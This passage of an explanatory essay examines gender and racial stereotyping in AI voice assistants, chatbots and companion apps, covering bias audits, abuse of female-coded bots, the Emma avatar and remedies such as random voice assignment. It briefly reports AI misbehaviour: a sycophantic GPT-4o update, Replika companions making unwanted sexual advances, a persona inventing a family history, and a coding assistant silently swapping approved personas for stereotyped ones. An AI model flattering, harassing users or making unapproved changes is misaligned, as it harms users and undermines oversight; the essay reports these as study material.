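The results also depend on who listens. Men attracted only to women were more likely than the other groups to describe the flirtatious female voices in sexual terms when the voices read suggestive scripts, and less likely to describe them negatively. One participant in another group thought a voice sounded like a teenage boy's idea of what was sexy. A company that tested these voices only on the first group would hear fewer complaints than Ross and colleagues did.

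### Changing the user's voice

The tests above look for stereotypes in the persona. Other audits keep the product the same and change the user's apparent identity. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, using eight models that process speech without first turning it into text. They collected 1,370 recordings in which a man and a woman spoke the same words, and matched the pairs for accent, approximate age and length.

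The models had to choose which of two terms better described each speaker. There were 12 pairs of jobs, such as lawyer and legal assistant, and 12 pairs of adjectives, such as logical and emotional. With three wordings of the question, this made 49,320 choices per model for jobs and the same number for adjectives. The researchers summarised the choices as a log odds ratio:

log[(*men given male terms* × *women given female terms*) / (*women given male terms* × *men given female terms*)]

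A score of zero means the speaker's gender made no difference, and a positive score means the choices followed the stereotype. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for jobs, 0.63. A model would get about this score if it chose the stereotypically female job for 58% of women and 42% of men.

Three of the eight models showed no significant bias, but for two of them, Voxtral and Llama-Omni, this may be because they couldn't tell men's voices from women's. They did no better than chance, while Gemini Pro was right 99% of the time. Models that recognised gender better were generally more biased. GPT-4o Audio wouldn't state a speaker's gender, but its choices still showed a small bias. A safeguard that stops a model from naming a user's gender may therefore leave the stereotype in place.

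To compare speech with text, the researchers gave four models written versions of the same words, each introduced by a man's or a woman's name. For jobs, Gemini Pro's bias score was 0.63 with speech and 0.23 with text, and two other models were also more biased with speech. GPT-4o Audio was less biased with speech, scoring 0.09 compared with 0.40 for text. A voice may be a stronger signal of gender than a name, so the comparison doesn't show that a model is more prejudiced when given speech.

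The test was deliberately artificial. Few people play a chatbot a recording of everyday speech and ask whether the speaker is a lawyer or a legal assistant. The models also had to choose one of the two, even though the sensible answer was usually that nobody could tell. Holtermann and colleagues accepted this because they needed recordings of men and women saying the same things, which are scarce. Without them, a difference in answers could be due to what people said. When they asked for free-form profiles instead, Gemini Pro still used "authoritative" much more for men and "collaborative" much more for women.

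The researchers also surveyed 1,000 Americans about voice systems that infer personal attributes, such as gender and ethnicity, to shape their answers. About 44% said they would avoid such a system. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 43% were strongly concerned, compared with 8% of daily users. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but a company that relies on feedback from its most frequent users could badly underestimate the objections of people it hopes to attract.

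### Changing the user's name

Some chatbots remember a user's name, so researchers can test for stereotyping by changing the name and comparing the answers. In a 2024 study at OpenAI, Eloundou and colleagues took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. A language model then judged whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, which let the team study huge numbers of private chats without people reading them.

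Chatbots often answer the same question differently by chance, so one pair of answers is weak evidence of stereotyping. For example, when a user asked for five projects for "ECE", ChatGPT sometimes suggested projects for early childhood education and sometimes for engineering, and the user's name affected how often it suggested each. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference between the names disappeared. To allow for chance, they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, such as engineering for Mary and education for John, from the rate of ordinary ones.

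The team found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of answers to randomly chosen English prompts. The rate depended heavily on the task. When users asked for a story, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Reinforcement learning reduced bias roughly 3- to 12-fold in the four models the team compared.

The low overall rate is reassuring only about the kind of stereotype the test can detect. The test changes only the name in a message, so it misses any bias triggered by the way a person writes or the subjects they raise. The 66 tasks covered only about a third of prompts. The language model's judgements matched people's less closely on race than on gender, so the racial results are less certain.

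OpenAI still uses a much narrower version of this test. According to the 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 (a safety report published with the model), the test uses just over 600 difficult prompts and compares only male and female names. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1, and its score was within the margin of error of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's. OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 and published the scores in a chart without discussing them.

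The results are useful for spotting a sudden deterioration, but harder to interpret as a measure of everyday bias. OpenAI picked prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini, so the prompts may miss stereotypes that only newer models have. It divides the scores by ten because it considers the prompts about ten times as hard as normal traffic, but that ratio could easily change from one model to the next. GPT-4o still does the grading, so the test can also miss any stereotype that GPT-4o doesn't detect.

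### Testing the app itself

Most of these audits tested a model or a voice outside the product that people use. A researcher can instead sign up for the product and record what appears, as in the walk-through of five companion apps described earlier. This is slow, and few people could hold hundreds of conversations in exactly the same way.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) used a language model to play nine different users of the companion app Replika. The simulated users exchanged 1,674 pairs of messages with the live app. Replika, like most companion apps, doesn't let outside software connect to it directly, so they used a program that controls a web browser. Companions can behave differently once they know someone, so each simulated user first had 40 exchanges about ordinary subjects such as childhood and hobbies.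 A check made the simulated user rewrite messages that were out of character.

The Replika study was designed to find harmful replies, and it can't isolate gender stereotypes. The simulated user's gender determined whether Replika was a boyfriend or a girlfriend, so both changed together. Researchers could easily adapt the method by pairing the same simulated user with a boyfriend and a girlfriend, repeating each conversation many times, and comparing how often the companion gave in, flattered the user or expressed jealousy. They would have to test both companions at about the same time, because the company could change the app without warning.

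### How an audit could find a commercial cause

Audits can identify causes that researchers can change. Holtermann and colleagues lowered the pitch of the highest voices in their recordings to match the lowest. Gemini Pro chose stereotypically female adjectives for the high voices 61% of the time before the change and 47% after it, about the same as for naturally low voices. This is good evidence that pitch caused much of the difference. But outsiders can't change how a company makes money, so they can't test a commercial cause this way.

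The same audit result can have different causes. Wang and colleagues think Asian personas were more submissive in all three models because of the text the models were trained on. If so, a companion app could sell a submissive Asian character that nobody at the company had asked for. Someone did put "breathy" in the prompts for the ElevenLabs voices, but a listening test can't show whether that person had seen sales figures or was repeating a cliché.

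Internal test results would be the most direct evidence, because they could show whether a firm knew that a stereotyped design earned more and acted on that knowledge. The dates of the tests matter, because a company may run a test to justify a design it has already chosen. The rejected designs matter too, because if a firm kept a stereotyped voice that did worse in its own test than one it rejected, profit would be a poor explanation for the choice.

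It would also help to know at what stage a stereotype entered the product. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers disclose information about a system's supply chain and test it under different design decisions. A companion company could repeat the submissiveness questionnaire at each stage of development. In this invented example, the numbers are the gap between Asian and white characters:

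| Stage | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model on its own | 5 | 5 |
| With the company's instructions for the character | 5 | 6 |
| After training for longer conversations | 5 | 14 |

The stereotype in Company A's product came from the language model, and the company did nothing about it. Most of the stereotype in Company B's product appeared when the company trained the character to keep people talking. If nothing else changed at that stage, the pursuit of engagement would have caused that part of the stereotype, even if nobody at Company B noticed or wanted it.

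Researchers without access to internal records could compare apps that make money in different ways. If the pursuit of engagement drives stereotyping, apps funded by advertising should show more of it than apps funded by subscriptions. The comparison would be most useful if the apps were built on the same language model. Even then, a romance app and a homework app attract people who want different things, so a difference in stereotyping might reflect the users more than the revenue model.

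A change in one company's incentives would be more informative. Suppose an app switches from subscriptions to advertising, and its score on a stereotyping test rises from 20 to 29 over six months. Over the same period, similar apps that keep their subscriptions go from 20 to 24. The estimated effect of the switch is the difference between the two changes:

(29 − 20) − (24 − 20) = 5

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all the apps, such as an update to a shared language model, but not the effect of anything else the company did at the same time. In 2025, for example, ElevenLabs's website prominently advertised categories such as "seductive" and "sultry", which contained almost only female voices. The company later made these categories less prominent and began offering equal numbers of male and female voices in them. Nobody outside the company knows whether it was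 responding to sales, criticism or something else, and the listening test came too late to measure how the earlier voices sounded to people.

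## Who is harmed, and how good is the evidence?

An audit can find that a product is stereotyped even if the stereotype harms nobody. Critics say that stereotyped AI products harm the people who use them, the people they portray (who may never use them), and workers whose jobs the products imitate. There is good evidence that some people abuse female-coded bots, though many of the percentages quoted are unreliable. There is very little evidence for the most serious claim, that using these bots makes people treat real women or minorities worse.

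### Harm to users

Some companion apps make unwanted sexual advances to users. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) examines this problem on Replika, including how users reacted. Companions may also leave people lonelier. *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* (Courquet-Lesaulnier, 2026) quotes a co-author of a Stanford study of Character.AI, who said that many people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

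An AI companion with no apparent gender could still pester people or leave them lonely, so neither problem requires a stereotype. Stereotyping is more clearly to blame when users get worse service because of it, as when a chatbot bases its university recommendations on race.

### How assistants answered harassment

In February 2017 Leah Fessler, writing for Quartz, made sexual comments to Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home and recorded the replies. Fessler repeated the comments to see whether the replies became firmer. Siri answered "You're a bitch" with "I'd blush if I could", which UNESCO later used as a title, and said "stop" only after Fessler had said "You're sexy" eight times. Repeating harmless remarks such as "You are a giraffe" didn't make Siri say "stop", so Apple had apparently written that reply for persistent harassment. Alexa thanked Fessler for some of the insults, Cortana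 answered a request for sex with "Nope", and Google Home misunderstood most of the comments.

Quartz's test shows what replies the companies had written, but not how often customers made such remarks or whether a coy answer encouraged them to make more. Quartz also asserted that women's voices "make more money", but mentioned only research on preferences.

Brookings' *Voice assistants have a gender bias problem* describes a 2020 repeat of the test, in which most replies, including Siri's, condemned the harassment more clearly. Amazon had already changed Alexa's replies in spring 2017, according to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa’s responses*. If coy replies encourage abuse, Alexa should have received less of it after the change. Amazon could check this in its logs, but it doesn't appear to have published any figures.

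A chatbot can give coy replies that nobody scripted. In *#MeToo Alexa*, Cercas Curry and Rieser compared several kinds of system and found that commercial ones mainly avoided answering. Chatbots trained on data were often incoherent, and some of their replies could come across as flirtatious.

### How often do people abuse these bots?

The most alarming figure is that up to 50% of exchanges with machines are abusive. The law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa gives it in an essay on the University of Technology Sydney website and attributes it to a 2025 study. Briefly's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* identifies the study's journal as the *Journal of Development Policy and Practice*. But a Bentley University article online by April 2024 had already credited the researcher Sheryl Brahnam with a range of 10% to 50%, so the 2025 study may have repeated an older estimate. "Up to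 50%" also leaves out the lower end of that range.

The other common figures are second-hand too:

| Figure | Original source | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of interactions were sexually explicit | The chief executive of Robin Labs, describing its bot for drivers | Quartz |
| 10% to 44% of exchanges were abusive | An unnamed study from 2020 | UTS |
| 18% of interactions with a female agent focused on sex, 10% with a male one and 2% with a robot of no gender | An unnamed experiment from 2023 | UTS |
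| 95,000 sexually harassing messages in one year | The Brazilian bank Bradesco, describing its chatbot, BIA | UTS |

Robin Labs and Bradesco were at least describing messages from their own users. Bradesco's total works out at about 260 harassing messages a day, which is a lot, but it doesn't show what share of all messages were harassing. The share would be 9.5% if BIA received a million messages that year, but less than 0.1% if it received 100 million.

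None of the totals can show that a bot's gender caused the abuse, because that requires a comparison with a similar bot of another gender. In the 2023 experiment, which made this comparison, the female agent attracted 16 percentage points more sexual talk than the robot did, and the male agent attracted eight points more. On these figures, about half of the difference between the female agent and the robot came from giving the agent a gendered, humanlike form, whether male or female. The experiment also measured sexual talk, which isn't necessarily abuse.

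Records of real conversations are more informative than a single percentage. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collects abusive messages that people sent to three working systems: a social chatbot, a rule-based chatbot and one designed for practical tasks. The New Statesman (2021) reports that researchers saw severe gender-based abuse of their own bot's female persona, but that some abuse came from frustration with the system. Someone who swears at a female voice because it keeps mishearing an address might well have sworn at a male voice too.

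Other reports are more anecdotal. In 2023 a start-up called Bubbles let people talk to ChatGPT through a blonde female avatar, and some tried sexual innuendo on it (Albergotti, 2023, *A startup let users talk to ChatGPT through a female avatar*). A press report in the AI Incident Database describes Replika users who openly abused their companions or acted out violent fantasies with them. These cases show that such abuse happens, but not how common it is.

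### Emma

The newest case involves race as well as gender. On 9 November 2026 the Seattle company Nuance Labs released a lifelike video avatar called Emma. Its *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) introduces Emma as a persona "you'll actually want to meet face-to-face". Emma has the face and voice of Courtney Goffney, a Black actress. Within a week, critics were calling the avatar digital blackface, as Hill reported in *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (2026).

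Goffney agreed to license her likeness and was paid. Jalloh (2026), in *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, accepts this but asks who decided that the face should be a Black woman's. Nuance Labs says it considered more than 200 performers, which doesn't answer the question. The company may have expected a Black woman's face to appeal to customers, or it may have thought Goffney was the best performer.

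Courquet-Lesaulnier argues that Emma revives the "mammy", the stereotype of a Black woman who exists to comfort others, and gives people a Black woman they can say anything to. This is an interpretation of Emma's appeal, and no report by early December 2026 appears to have counted how many users were abusive. Nuance Labs says people had more than a million conversations with Emma and a second avatar, Nora, in the first two weeks. Viral clips are a poor sample of those conversations because people share the strangest ones.

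Goffney herself finds the clips "very hilarious", according to *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* (Skinner, 2026). She also likes how Emma pushes back against rude comments, so people have made at least some.

Most personas portray a group, but Emma also portrays one identifiable person. Strangers have begun to recognise Goffney in public, and she wants people to understand that she and Emma are separate. Jalloh points out that a licence covers what an actress agrees to now, not what a company might want to use her face to say in two years.

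### Playing a game with a "female" bot

The finding mentioned earlier, that people exploit bots labelled female more than humans with the same label, comes from *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024). In the experiment, 402 people in Britain played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 100.

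The points were worth money. Each participant played once with each of eight partners, labelled as a human or a bot and as male, female, non-binary or of no gender. Whatever the label, a computer chose the partner's move at random. Participants also predicted each partner's move, so the researchers could tell whether a participant who defected was exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate or didn't trust the partner to cooperate.

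The most striking result is that 48.6% of defections against female partners were exploitative, compared with 18.4% of those against male partners. But these are shares of defections, and people defected less often against female partners. Multiplying each share by the rate of defection gives the share of all games, with human and bot partners combined:

| Partner's label | Participant cooperated | Participant exploited partner | Participant defected out of distrust |
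|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 58.6% | 20.1% | 21.3% |
| Male | 39.7% | 11.1% | 49.2% |
| Non-binary | 50.0% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| No gender | 48.6% | 18.9% | 32.5% |

People cooperated most with female partners, but they also exploited them nearly twice as often as they exploited male partners. They exploited non-binary partners and partners with no gender about as often as female ones. Male partners were the exception because people usually expected them to defect, and people can only exploit cooperation they expect.

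The bias was similar towards humans and bots. People cooperated with 55% of bots labelled female and 40% of those labelled male, compared with 62% and 39% for humans. When people defected, they were more likely to be exploiting a bot than a human, and most likely if the bot was female. The paper's detailed results show that distrust was most common towards male humans, although its abstract describes male bots as more distrusted than male humans.

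This is good evidence that people apply their existing beliefs about men and women to bots. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that treating bots this way could also encourage harmful habits, but they didn't test that.

### Does it change how people treat real women?

Vijeyarasa describes a risk that abuse of bots could spread to people, and Brahnam has said that practising abuse on bots "lends itself to real world abuse". Both are opinions, and neither writer cites an experiment that found this effect.

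*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports the best experiments on whether people's behaviour towards bots carries over to other people. In two preregistered studies, 4,171 American adults played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a program that the researchers described as either a bot or a human. They then played with a new partner who really was human.

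In the first study, people whose first partner was a supposed bot had about half the odds of cooperating with the next person (odds ratio 0.48). If 60% of people would otherwise cooperate, about 42% of this group would. Each new pair joined two people who had started with the same kind of partner, so two uncooperative people may have discouraged each other. The researchers mixed the pairs in the second study to make the test stricter, and they report spillover across both studies.

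People also cooperated more with the next person if their first partner had copied their previous move, a strategy called tit for tat. If the first partner had always defected, people became less cooperative as the second game went on. How a companion app behaves might therefore influence its users more than its apparent gender does.

These results make spillover plausible, but the bots had no gender or race, and people played the second game straight after the first. If dealing with any bot makes people slightly less cooperative with everyone, that is a reason to worry about bots in general. The narrower claim about sexism requires female-coded bots to change how people treat women in particular.

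Researchers could test that claim by randomly giving households otherwise identical assistants with a male or female voice, then observing six months later how the users treated men and women in a negotiation. If the critics are right, users of the female voice would treat women worse than the other group did, without treating men equally badly. No published experiment appears to have done this for gender or race, and no long-term study appears to have followed users to see how they treated women or minorities. Hardly anyone has tested the claim, so it could still be true.

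### Workers in the jobs that bots imitate

There is slightly better evidence that stereotyped products can change what people believe about jobs. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) cites a study of Google image search in which changing the balance of men and women in the results shifted people's beliefs about the actual balance in a job. People also rated the results more highly when they matched occupational stereotypes, so a search company that relied on ratings would have little reason to make its results less stereotyped.

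Bots could have a similar effect. Brookings cites a 2016 study in which personal-assistant bots were almost all female, while those for "serious business" such as law and finance were almost all male. Image generators can also misrepresent who works. Leppälampi and colleagues asked DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, for images of people in jobs that ranged from almost entirely female to almost entirely male, and got 39 women and 272 men. Ideogram, another generator, produced 153 women and 138 men for the same jobs, so the imbalance wasn't inevitable.

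However, someone who believes that few women are lawyers may still be willing to hire one. The image-search study also looked only at pictures, and a voice assistant that books meetings may influence people's beliefs less.

Workers can also be harmed even if customers' beliefs don't change. Bentley University's article mentions customers who cursed at human support staff because they mistook them for bots. This could happen more often as bots sound more human, and callers who are used to female bots might make the mistake more often with women. Job losses are a separate harm, because a call centre worker replaced by a bot is equally affected whether the bot sounds male or female.

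### Could the products be harmless, or even welcome?

In *How Can I Help You?*, an experiment on the gender of chatbots and similar agents, participants thought a more feminine agent was appropriate in stereotypically feminine situations. The more hostile their sexism, the more they wanted the agent's gender to match the situation. A company might argue that its products reflect sexism without adding to it, and these results give that some support. The sexism may well have come first, but the experiment can't rule out some influence in the other direction. The argument is also awkward for a company, because the results suggest that the customers who most want a stereotyped bot may be the most hostile to women.

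Some people also want a persona from their own group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, women cooperated with 61% of bots labelled female and 44% of those labelled male. Men also cooperated more with bots labelled female (48%) than with those labelled male (36%). Vijeyarasa criticises female defaults but accepts that female personas can help women, and says that chatbots about sexual and reproductive health have made it easier for young Kenyans to get information. These are good arguments for offering female personas, but not for making them deferential or flirtatious.

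Removing signs of a group can also do harm, as critics of accent conversion argue. Emma shows how hard it can be to avoid both problems. Goffney asked for limits on what Emma could say about race, politics and religion, because she wanted Emma's identity to be separate from her own. In a video that Courquet-Lesaulnier quotes, Goffney said that Emma is clearly Black, but "she is not going to talk about that with you". The limits should stop Emma from inventing a Black family history, as Meta's Liv did. They also mean that if a Black user wants to talk about racism, Emma will change the subject, even though it is presented as Black.

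## What reduces stereotyping, and what does it cost the company?

The cheapest way for a company to answer criticism of a female default voice is to remove the default. Apple did this with Siri, and Google went further by assigning voices at random. Other remedies change the voice itself, the persona's behaviour, or how a company decides what to release. Companies have tried several of these but have published almost nothing about the results.

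### Letting users choose a voice

Until 2021, Siri's standard voice was female in 17 of its 21 languages, including American English, according to *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021). That April, Apple removed the default and had users choose a voice at set-up (Apple, 2021). Fortune (2021) described the change as finally following UNESCO's advice. Americans could choose from two male and two female voices, according to The Conversation. By August 2026, Siri had eight American voices and four British ones, according to Mayo.

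To let users choose Siri's voice, Apple had to record more voices and add a step to set-up. Neither is likely to have cost much by Apple's standards, and users who choose their own voice have little reason to complain about it. But Apple hasn't said which voices people chose, so nobody outside the company knows how much the change reduced the share of phones with a female voice.

The reduction may have been modest. In the German survey described earlier, 66% of people who used voice assistants wanted a female voice and 10% wanted a male one. If these users got the voice they wanted and the rest split evenly, 78% would still have a female voice, even though the company would no longer be imposing a stereotype.

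### Assigning voices at random

Google's method works against users' preferences a little more. In September 2019, Google added a second voice in nine languages and regional varieties, including German, Korean and British English. *New voices for your Google Assistant in nine countries* (Ward, 2019) explained that new users in those places would have a 50/50 chance of starting with either voice. The settings menu showed the voices as colours, without mentioning gender. In a later post for the assistant's fifth birthday, Google said people could think of "red" as traditionally female-sounding and "orange" as traditionally male-sounding.

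Random assignment relies on the fact that many people never change a setting. The German survey gives a rough idea of what that could do. The last row below assumes that one in five people who get a gender they didn't want will switch:

| Policy | Share with a female voice | Share with a gender they didn't want |
|---|---|---|
| Female default, nobody switches | 100% | 10% |
| Everyone chooses | 78% | 0% |
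| Random voice, nobody switches | 50% | 38% |
| Random voice, some switch | 56% | 30% |

On these assumptions, random assignment evens out the voices far more than choice does, but it also gives many more people a voice they wouldn't have picked. How much that matters depends on how strong their preferences are, which the survey didn't measure. Ward wrote that many people are surprised to find they don't always stay with the voice they've been using, which suggests that some preferences are weak.

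Because Google assigned voices at random, it could have measured the cost by comparing how many speakers with the "red" and "orange" voices were still in use a year later. That would be the best available evidence on whether a woman's voice is worth anything to a maker of smart speakers, but Google has published no such comparison.

The policy also didn't carry over to Google's next assistant, Gemini, which at first had only one voice at a time.

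*A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) mentions a proposal to have assistants choose a voice at random or switch between several. It also points out that people infer gender from other cues. The name is an obvious one, and *Alexa, Google, Siri* classes Alexa and Siri as female names and Google Assistant as neutral. It adds that people named Alexa have reported sexist abuse and harassment because of the shared name. Amazon could add a male voice fairly cheaply, as it eventually did, but Alexa is also the brand and the word that wakes the device. Changing the name would mean teaching hundreds of millions of customers a new one.

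### Selling an ambiguous voice

In 2022 Apple added an American Siri voice that the press described as gender-neutral. It appeared in the menu as "Voice 5" and had the file name "Quinn", according to Silicon Republic's *Apple’s latest iOS beta gives Siri a new LGBTQ+ voice* (2022). Apple confirmed that a member of the LGBTQ+ community had recorded it. Apple presented it as a way to make Siri more personal, and didn't mention stereotypes. Two years later, Blakemore reported that gender-free voices were still underused, despite several proposals for them.

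A rough gender-ambiguous voice takes minutes to make, so production costs aren't the obstacle. The shopping experiment in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* used a masculine voice raised by two and three semitones and a feminine voice lowered by the same amounts. Raising a voice by three semitones increases its frequency by about 19%, for example from 120 to 143 hertz.

It is harder to make listeners hear the resulting voice as gender-ambiguous. The researchers asked people to give names to the two best candidate voices. They chose the raised masculine voice because 66.7% of its names were ambiguous, compared with 62.5% for the lowered feminine voice. About a third of the names for the chosen voice were still gendered.

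A voice that people struggle to categorise seems to reduce trust little on average, but the experiments with product descriptions found that it can make a product less appealing. If a company offers the voice as one option among many, as Apple did, only the people who want it will hear it. This avoids nearly all of the commercial risk but does little to change what most users hear. Making the voice the default would do more to reduce stereotyping, but the company would also take on that risk.

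### Firmer replies to abuse

Companies can also keep the voice and change how the persona responds to harassment. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked many people to rate existing chatbots' replies to abuse. Polite refusals scored well with everyone. Ratings of other replies depended on the rater's age and the severity of the abuse.

But a reply that seems appropriate to an onlooker may not stop the abuser. The best evidence on that comes from Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*. Their chatbot was competing for the Alexa Prize, a contest in which Amazon lets university teams try out bots on real Alexa users. From May to August 2020, whenever the software detected an offensive remark, it picked one type of reply and used it for the rest of the conversation. The table shows five of the eight types,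 each used in more than 1,700 conversations:

| Type of reply | User offended again | Average length of the rest of the conversation, if the user stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 92% | 1.1 turns |
| Asking why the user said it | 95% | 1.1 turns |
| Polite refusal, then a new topic | 47% | 13.5 turns |
| Objection, then a new topic | 47% | 12.3 turns |
| Sympathy, then a new topic | 43% | 13.1 turns |

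The change of topic accounted for nearly all of the reduction in repeat offending. A user who hears only "I'd rather not talk about that" has to decide what to say next, and usually says something offensive again. If the bot asks about a favourite musician, the user can easily answer that instead. Using the person's name as well cut repeat offending to 41%, though the team could test this only on people who had given a name.

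The replies that halved repeat abuse also kept people talking, which is an unusually convenient result for a company. Telling users that a remark was inappropriate worked as well as politely avoiding it, as long as the bot then changed the subject.

A company that looked only at the numbers might still choose a worse reply. In the sympathetic reply, the bot said it would talk about the subject if it could, and apologised for disappointing the user. When Alexa's female voice says this in response to a sexual remark, it comes close to the obliging manner UNESCO complained about. The sympathetic reply did about 3.5 percentage points better than the polite refusal with a new topic, but Li and colleagues say they need more data to be sure of the difference. They also warn that if a bot never objects to users' behaviour, users may think it goes unnoticed.

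More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual. The researchers think this may be because Alexa had a female voice, but they had no male voice for comparison. The evidence is also limited because the contest's rules required them to keep customers satisfied, so they could not test some of the replies they wanted to.

The Brazilian bank Bradesco changed how its chatbot BIA replied to harassment and built an advertising campaign around the new replies. BIA had received 95,000 harassing messages in a year, and it began telling people that they couldn't use such words with it or anyone else. Cannes Lions' *BIA Against Harassment*, an entry for an advertising award, puts BIA's total at more than 1.2 billion interactions over five years. At that average rate, harassing messages made up about 0.04% of a year's interactions, far below the 10% to 50% that critics often quote for bots in general.

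Abuse appears to have risen after the change. The campaign drew another 513,180 offensive messages, and the entry describes its video as "bait" for them. Many probably came from people who wanted to see what BIA would say. The entry doesn't report whether abuse later fell below its old level, so it can't show that the replies worked.

It does show why a company might want to announce such a change. Cannes Lions credits the campaign with reaching 115 million people. According to the entry, interactions also rose by 70,000% within days, but that figure can't apply to BIA as a whole. Such a rise from the five-year average would mean about 460 million interactions a day, more than two for every person in Brazil. Still, Bradesco evidently thought standing up to harassment was good for its brand.

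### Making the product less human

A bot with less of a human identity gives people less to stereotype. In the previous section's experiment on sexual talk, a robot with no gender attracted far less of it than either a female or a male agent. A company could give its bot a functional name, drop the life story and stop it from claiming to have feelings.

The big chatbots already do some things to reduce stereotyping. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default* notes that ChatGPT's voices have fairly neutral names, such as Ember and Sol. A bank's chatbot could probably go further at little cost, since customers want to know their balance and don't need the bot to talk as if it had a personal life. Companies that use phone bots have more to lose. Truck drivers responded less often to a job offer once the caller disclosed that it was a bot, although hiding that fact is hardly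 a legitimate business need.

Companion apps would lose the most, because seeming human is a large part of what they sell. Rauh and colleagues walked through five apps and found 575 problems, 171 of which involved making a character seem human. Characters claimed to be hungry, referred to their past and suggested going out for coffee. Replika kept a diary of what the character had supposedly done while the user was away.

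Taking such features away from attached users can hurt them as well as the company. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users were distressed, and the company soon restored it for existing customers. That change concerned sex rather than stereotypes, but it suggests that companies should decide how human a companion character seems before people become attached to it. No company appears to have tested whether a less human persona reduces stereotyping in a live product without driving users away.

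### Why a second voice isn't enough

For the event platform described at the start, a female voice alone would have left organisers choosing based on gender, and a separate female character could have had a stereotyped personality.

Brennan and Cheong propose measuring what each agent does before offering the choice. Their test has 15 standard prompts covering situations such as solving a problem, comforting someone and making an ethical judgement. It places an agent on five seven-point scales:

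- collaborative to authoritative
- safety to efficiency
- exploratory to grounded
- verbose to concise
- adaptive to consistent

The team could use the test to check a simple voice switch by keeping the agent's instructions the same, changing only a cue to its gender, and seeing whether any score changed. They could also use it to check a second character by deciding in advance how it should differ, perhaps by being more concise, and confirming that it differed only in that way. If a female second character also turned out to be less authoritative, a stereotype would probably be the reason.

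Running 15 prompts 20 times each for two versions of an agent would be cheap, because a language model can produce the 600 answers in minutes. The scales may not be the best ones to use, though, because none directly measures warmth or deference, the traits that worried the team. A separate set of prompts tests whether an agent gives in to flattery and pressure.

The proposal is also largely untried. Brennan and Cheong tested characters with different personalities, but report no results for changing gender alone. They ran each prompt only once per character, all in a single conversation, and the characters often detected that they were being tested. A sceptical character and an earnest one sounded very different but gave much the same core advice. A persona's manner can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour, which supports their case for measuring that behaviour.

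A stereotype can get into a product without anyone choosing it. One team had written six personas for its own research tool, which searched an archive. After the team moved the tool to new software, three of the six were missing and three new ones had replaced them, apparently written by an AI coding assistant. Several of the new personas paired an ethnically coded name with a stereotyped role, such as an East Asian name for a technology critic. No customer had asked for this, and no one made money from it. A company could catch such a change by comparing the personas it releases with the ones it approved.

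### Changing how companies decide

Most of these remedies change one product. A company could instead change the tests it uses to decide which designs to keep, which would also affect every later product.

The simplest change is to report test results by group, since the version that does best overall can still drive some users away. But companies may not know their users' gender or race, and collecting that information creates privacy risks. A company could ask a few thousand volunteers for it instead. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI compared answers to users with different names, which shows that a developer can look for some group differences without asking users who they are. No maker of voice assistants or companion apps appears to publish its persona tests by group.

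Companies could also measure how a persona portrays people alongside how satisfied its users are. They might score each design for stereotyping with a questionnaire or a listening test, and reject any that scores above a set limit, however well it sells. The limit has to be firm, because a team under pressure to increase revenue will otherwise find a reason to make an exception.

In the invented test from the discussion of market feedback, such a rule would mean rejecting the stereotyped voice, which kept 40.5% of users for a year, in favor of the neutral voice, which kept 40%. The company would lose five subscribers per 1,000 users. At $10 a month, that is $600 a year, or 60 cents per original user. The total would be noticeable for a large app, but small enough that a company could decide to pay it. At the African travel agency, by contrast, refusing to indulge customers' prejudice against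 women's names could have halved the share of chats that led to a purchase.

OpenAI has made a similar promise about behaviour in general. After its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. The promise doesn't mention stereotypes, and outsiders can't easily check how often the company has acted on it.

Limits on optimising for engagement would go further. A companion app could stop rewarding creators for popular characters, or judge a persona by whether users still value it after six months instead of by minutes of use. Such limits would threaten revenue most directly, and no company appears to have tested their effect on stereotyping. The effect might be small. Rauh and colleagues recorded far more manipulative design than stereotyping, so an app could drop its daily rewards and the goodbye messages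 that make users feel guilty for leaving, and still offer many submissive girlfriend characters.

### Customer preference as a legal defence

American courts rejected the argument that customers prefer women long before anyone used it to defend Alexa. In 1967, Pan American World Airways refused to hire Celio Diaz as a flight attendant because he was a man. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows an employer to hire only one sex if sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the job requires it. Pan Am argued that passengers preferred women and that women were better at reassuring them.

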